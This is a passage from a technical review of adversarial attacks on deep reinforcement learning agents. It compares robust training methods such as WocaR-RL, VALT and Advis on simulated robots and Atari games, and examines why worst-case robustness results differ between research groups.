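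### Why a failed attack proves little

A test covers only some of the allowed attackers, so its lowest score is an upper bound on the worst-case return. A high score may mean that the agent is robust, or only that the attackers were weak.

Newer attacks lowered this bound substantially for the ordinary PPO agent on Ant from the first section. Robust Sarsa (2020) reduced the agent's score to 268, and SA-RL (2021) reduced it to −872. Liang and colleagues list −2,580 under PA-AD (2022). An estimate based on the 2020 attack would therefore have overstated the worst-case return by at least 2,848.

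Agents trained to be robust can also seem more robust under a weak attack than they are. A RADIAL agent for the Atari game RoadRunner scored 44,675 without attack and 38,576 under projected gradient descent, which optimizes only for the current step. Under PA-AD it scored 1,290.

Sampling noise makes the bound less strict. Nakanishi and colleagues averaged 20 episodes per attack. One of their lowest scores is 1,566, with a standard deviation of 1,081 across episodes, so its standard error is about 240. The lowest of many such averages tends to be too low, as with estimates from a log, but rerunning the strongest attacker on new episodes would remove this bias.

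### Three learned attackers

Robust Sarsa trains a network to predict the return from each state and action without attacks. At each step, it searches for the false observation that leads the agent to the action with the lowest predicted return. An optional penalty in training keeps the predictions from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, which makes the search more reliable. The predictions don't account for later attacks, so Robust Sarsa can choose poor attacks when it attacks at every step. In the bridge example, it would push the agent towards the wide bridge, which has the lower return without attacks, and away from the narrow one, where later attacks would do much more harm.

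SA-RL is the attacker from ATLA, trained against a fixed agent. In principle it can learn the strongest attack, but it must search a large space because it chooses a change for every coordinate of the observation.

PA-AD, the attacker from PA-ATLA, chooses only how to push the agent's action, and a gradient step then computes the false observation. This gives the attacker a smaller space to search on robots with many sensors. However, it needs access to the agent's network, and the gradient step may not achieve the chosen push.

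### Results for WocaR-RL and VALT

Liang and colleagues tested WocaR-RL and five other methods on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Because results vary widely between training runs, they chose agents with medium performance from 30. They attacked each agent with 30 Robust Sarsa, 100 SA-RL and 100 PA-AD attackers, plus simpler attacks, and averaged each score over 50 episodes. The table gives the lowest score under any attack.

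| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −660 | 160 | 804 | −2,580 |
| SA-Reg | 2,512 | 856 | 1,042 | −1,296 |
| RADIAL | 2,674 | 1,439 | 1,395 | 1,544 |
| ATLA | 2,576 | 1,232 | 1,224 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,840 | 1,529 | 2,248 | 2,986 |
| WocaR-RL | 4,269 | 2,390 | 2,722 | 3,164 |

WocaR-RL scored highest on all four robots, leading PA-ATLA by between 6 per cent on Ant and 56 per cent on Hopper. It also trained on less data. On Hopper, it used 2 million environment steps and 2.3 hours, while PA-ATLA used 5 million steps and 5.2 hours. When all the methods had the same number of steps, the lead on Ant grew to 79 per cent.

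They also tested WocaR-RL on four Atari games with a budget of 3/255 and ten random seeds. PA-AD lowered its score from 21.0 to 19.7 in Pong, from 1,220 to 754 in BankHeist, from 31.2 to 12.3 in Freeway and from 44,156 to 8,239 in RoadRunner. No other method did better under PA-AD in any of these games, but WocaR-RL was robust only compared with those methods, since it still lost over 80 per cent of its score in RoadRunner.

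Nakanishi and colleagues used the same four robots and attack budgets to test VALT, which builds on soft actor-critic (SAC). They trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with both PPO and SAC, and they report scores for the agent from the median training seed. The table again gives the lowest score under any attack.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAC | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
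| SAC with SA-Reg's penalty | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| SAC trained in turns with an attacker | 1,823 | 3,198 | 1,343 | −354 |
| VALT-EPS | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |
| Best of the PPO methods | 3,504 | 1,806 | 3,791 | 3,196 |

VALT-EPS did best on HalfCheetah and Hopper. On Walker2d, SAC with a simple sensitivity penalty did better than either version of VALT. On Ant, PPO with the same penalty did better, but it used 10 million environment steps to VALT's 3 million. VALT used fewer steps on the other robots, from 0.5 million on Hopper to 1.5 million on Walker2d.

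The Hopper results are more informative about SAC than about VALT. Ordinary SAC, with no robust training, scored 2,979 under its worst attack, well above every PPO method. Nakanishi and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that SAC's reward for random actions can itself produce some robustness. Comparing a robust SAC agent with a robust PPO agent therefore measures the effect of the base algorithm as well as the defence.

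### Each agent needs its own attackers

The strength of a learned attacker depends on settings such as its learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 settings against agents from six defences. For each defence, they listed the strongest 5 per cent of settings, about 22. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 22 that share five settings would have a similarity of 5/39, or 0.13.

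The agents' lists of best attacker settings overlapped little, so someone who tunes an attacker on one agent and reuses the settings on another may overestimate the second agent's robustness. The overlap could also be low because many settings were almost equally strong, in which case chance would decide which ones appeared on each list. Testing each agent's best settings on all the other agents would show how much weaker an attack becomes when its settings are reused.

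Small searches can easily miss the strongest attacks. If 1 per cent of settings produce a strong attacker, a random search of 30 settings has a 74 per cent chance of missing them all. Andam and colleagues tried random searches of 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings for Robust Sarsa against PA-ATLA agents. None found a stronger attack than the full grid of settings did, although the larger searches came closer.

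Their main tests use 776 settings with three random seeds each, which makes 2,328 attackers per agent: 432 Robust Sarsa, 600 SA-RL and 1,296 PA-AD. Each SA-RL or PA-AD attacker trains for 2 million steps, as long as the agent does. Training all the attackers for one agent takes about 4.2 billion environment steps, roughly 2,000 times as many as training the agent.

Even a search this large misses strong attacks. On Walker2d, the strongest SA-RL attacker left PA-ATLA with a score of 4,701, but Robust Sarsa lowered it to 1,624. SA-RL can in principle learn any rule for choosing false observations, including the one Robust Sarsa follows, so its training must have failed to find an attack at least that strong.

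The ranking of the attacks also differed between studies. In Liang and colleagues' results, PA-AD was the strongest attack in 21 of 24 combinations of method and robot. In Andam and colleagues' results, it was strongest in only one of 18, while Robust Sarsa was strongest in ten and SA-RL in seven. Andam and colleagues changed the formula for PA-AD's gradient step, which may partly explain the difference.

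### The 2026 comparison

Andam and colleagues compared Advis with five other methods on three of the robots, with the same attack budgets as before. They trained every method with PPO for 2 million steps, using three seeds and the same network design. They ran each attack for 1,000 episodes. The table gives the nominal score and the lowest score under any learned attacker.

| Method | HalfCheetah, nominal | HalfCheetah, lowest | Hopper, nominal | Hopper, lowest | Walker2d, nominal | Walker2d, lowest |
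|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

Advis had the best score under its strongest attacker on all three robots. Its lead over the next best method was 2 per cent on HalfCheetah, 39 per cent on Hopper and 33 per cent on Walker2d.

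The lowest score depends on a single attacker, so Andam and colleagues also report CVaR, the average score under the most damaging 1 to 10 per cent of attackers. They chose it because averages over all attackers can hide severe failures. In one comparison of five agents under 432 PA-AD attacks, the mean and median both favoured an agent whose score some attackers reduced to almost zero, while another agent had no such failures.

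On HalfCheetah and Hopper, Advis had the highest CVaR at every fraction. On Walker2d, its CVaR was higher than SA-Reg's at fractions up to 2 per cent and lower above that. A few attackers badly damaged SA-Reg, but many others damaged it less than they damaged Advis.

CVaR over attackers depends on which attackers the tester includes. Suppose 5 of 100 attackers lower an agent's score to 1,000 and the other 95 leave it at 5,000, so that CVaR at 5 per cent is 1,000. If the tester adds 100 badly tuned attackers that also leave the score at 5,000, the worst 5 per cent consists of ten attackers, and CVaR rises to 3,000 even though the agent is no more robust. Comparisons between agents in one study avoid part of this problem because all the agents face the same grid of settings, but CVaR figures from different studies are hard to compare.

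Advis was also the fastest of the robust methods to train, even when its batch size was close to theirs. On HalfCheetah, its usual version took 74 per cent as long as ordinary PPO. In the slower version with smaller batches, convex relaxation took about 22 per cent of the training time and the Advis loss about 4 per cent. Data collection took 62 per cent of the training time for PA-ATLA, the slowest method.

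Some smaller tests compared Advis only with SA-Reg and RADIAL. On a fourth robot, Swimmer, Advis's lowest score was the highest of the three methods, at 78 against 74 for SA-Reg. Advis also led on all three original robots when A3C, another training algorithm, replaced PPO and Robust Sarsa was the only attack, though on Hopper it led by only 996 to 992. With PPO and larger attack budgets, Advis stayed ahead, but its scores fell substantially. On Walker2d, raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.1 lowered its score under Robust Sarsa from 3,190 to 910.

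### Why the results for WocaR-RL disagree

WocaR-RL had the best scores under attack in 2022 and the worst in 2026. Nakanishi and colleagues also trained and tested it in 2025, which makes three sets of results, each from a different research group.

| Lowest score of WocaR-RL | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 | 1,566 | −89 |
| Hopper | 2,390 | 1,575 | 596 |
| Walker2d | 2,722 | 3,791 | 185 |
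| Ant | 3,164 | −637 | Not tested |

Under attack, WocaR-RL scored −88.8 on HalfCheetah in 2026, which is about what a robot earns if it makes no progress. Without an attack, it had the highest scores of the six methods on both HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so its agents had learned the task.

Some of the fall in 2025 was due to new attackers. The lowest scores on HalfCheetah and Ant came from SAC-trained PA-AD attackers, which Liang and colleagues had not used. Without these attackers, the lowest scores would have been 2,630 and 896, still far below the 2022 figures. On Walker2d, though, WocaR-RL did better in 2025 than in the original study and was the most robust of the PPO methods.

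The 2022 and 2026 studies differ in many ways:

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Original program | New program |
| Agent's network | Recurrent, with memory | Two ordinary layers, without memory |
| Attack budget used to train the critic | Fixed at 0.01 | Rises to the full test budget |
| Learned attackers per agent | 230 | 2,328 |
| Choice of agent | Medium performer out of 30 | Three training seeds |
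| Reported score | Average of 50 episodes | Average of the middle half of 1,000 episodes |

Andam and colleagues read the original code as using a fixed budget of 0.01, but the pseudocode that Liang and colleagues published shows a rising budget. If the code did use 0.01, the critic predicted the effect of attacks one fifteenth as large as those in the HalfCheetah tests. The strong results of 2022 would then provide little evidence of how accurate such a critic is at the full budget.

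The penalty on sensitivity to false observations may also differ. Andam and colleagues tested each method on its own, without the SA-Reg penalty that earlier studies had added to methods such as ATLA. WocaR-RL has a weighted version of this penalty built in. The new pseudocode includes it, but the list of tuned settings gives only one robustness coefficient, although the method has two, so it is unclear how strong the penalty was in the 2026 runs.

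The larger number of attackers cannot fully explain the difference between the 2022 and 2026 results. Adding attackers can only lower an agent's lowest score, but SA-Reg's score on HalfCheetah rose from 2,512 in 2022 to 3,796 in 2026, and RADIAL's rose from 2,674 to 4,028. The agents, the simulator or the scoring method must also have changed. ATLA's and PA-ATLA's scores fell along with WocaR-RL's, so the cause of the drop may not be specific to WocaR-RL.

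The published results do not show whether a change in the agents or a change in the tests caused the fall. Attacking the original 2022 agents with the 2026 attackers would separate the two, but old software makes this difficult. According to Andam and colleagues, saved agents from earlier studies work only with the programs that produced them and with unmaintained versions of MuJoCo.

### How much the Advis lead means

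On HalfCheetah, Advis led RADIAL by 83 points, 4,111 to 4,028. The standard deviation between episodes was 729 for Advis and 533 for RADIAL. Averaging 1,000 episodes measures a particular agent's score fairly precisely, but three training seeds are weak evidence of how another training run would score. The leads on Hopper and Walker2d are larger, at about 440 and 530 points, but they also come from only three seeds.

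The lead on Walker2d also depends on which attacks the test includes. PA-ATLA came second because Robust Sarsa lowered its score to 1,624. Without Robust Sarsa, PA-ATLA would have ranked first, with a lowest score of 3,737 against SA-RL and PA-AD, compared with Advis's 2,155 against SA-RL.

Andam and colleagues chose each method's final settings by its scores against the full set of attackers and then reported scores against the same attackers. This favours settings that did well by chance. Suppose ten candidates are equally robust, but their measured scores vary with a standard deviation of 300. On average, the best of them will score about 460 points above their true level, which is close to the leads on Hopper and Walker2d. All six methods had this advantage, so part of it cancels in the comparison, but methods with more candidates gain more from it. The listed search covers at least 135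 combinations of settings for Advis, at most 72 for SA-Reg and up to 324 for WocaR-RL. Using some attackers only for the final test would remove the bias.

Because Advis ran more environments in parallel than the other methods, it trained on larger batches and with a different range of learning rates. Andam and colleagues ran a version with a similar batch size to compare training times, but they don't report its scores under attack. So some of the difference in robustness could come from the larger batches rather than from the estimate of the worst-case return.

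Another problem is that the reported scores are interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of episodes. For example, a robot that earns 4,000 in 80 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest has an average return of 3,200 but an interquartile mean of 4,000. A test of worst-case behaviour should count such failures. The same measure applies to every method, but it favours those whose agents fail completely in a minority of episodes.

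Advis's robustness came with low nominal scores on two of the robots. On Hopper, it had the lowest nominal score of the six methods, 955 points below SA-Reg. On Walker2d, it scored above RADIAL but at least 1,150 points below the other four. If some episodes are free of attacks and the rest face the strongest attacker found for each agent, Advis earns the highest average on either robot only when more than about 68 per cent of episodes are attacked. On HalfCheetah, the threshold is 28 per cent. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst outcomes might accept the lower nominal scores even if attacks are less frequent than this.

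Andam and colleagues designed both Advis and the test. This is a reason for caution, because WocaR-RL led on every task when its designers tested it and on none when the other two groups did. Researchers usually know best how to tune their own method, so this can happen even if they don't intend to favour it.

These scores also cover only simulated robots and Atari games, with attacks that can change every part of an observation, but only by a small amount. Liang and colleagues point out that real attackers may work differently, for example by placing a patch in view of a camera. A patch changes a few pixels by much more than the tested attacks are allowed to.
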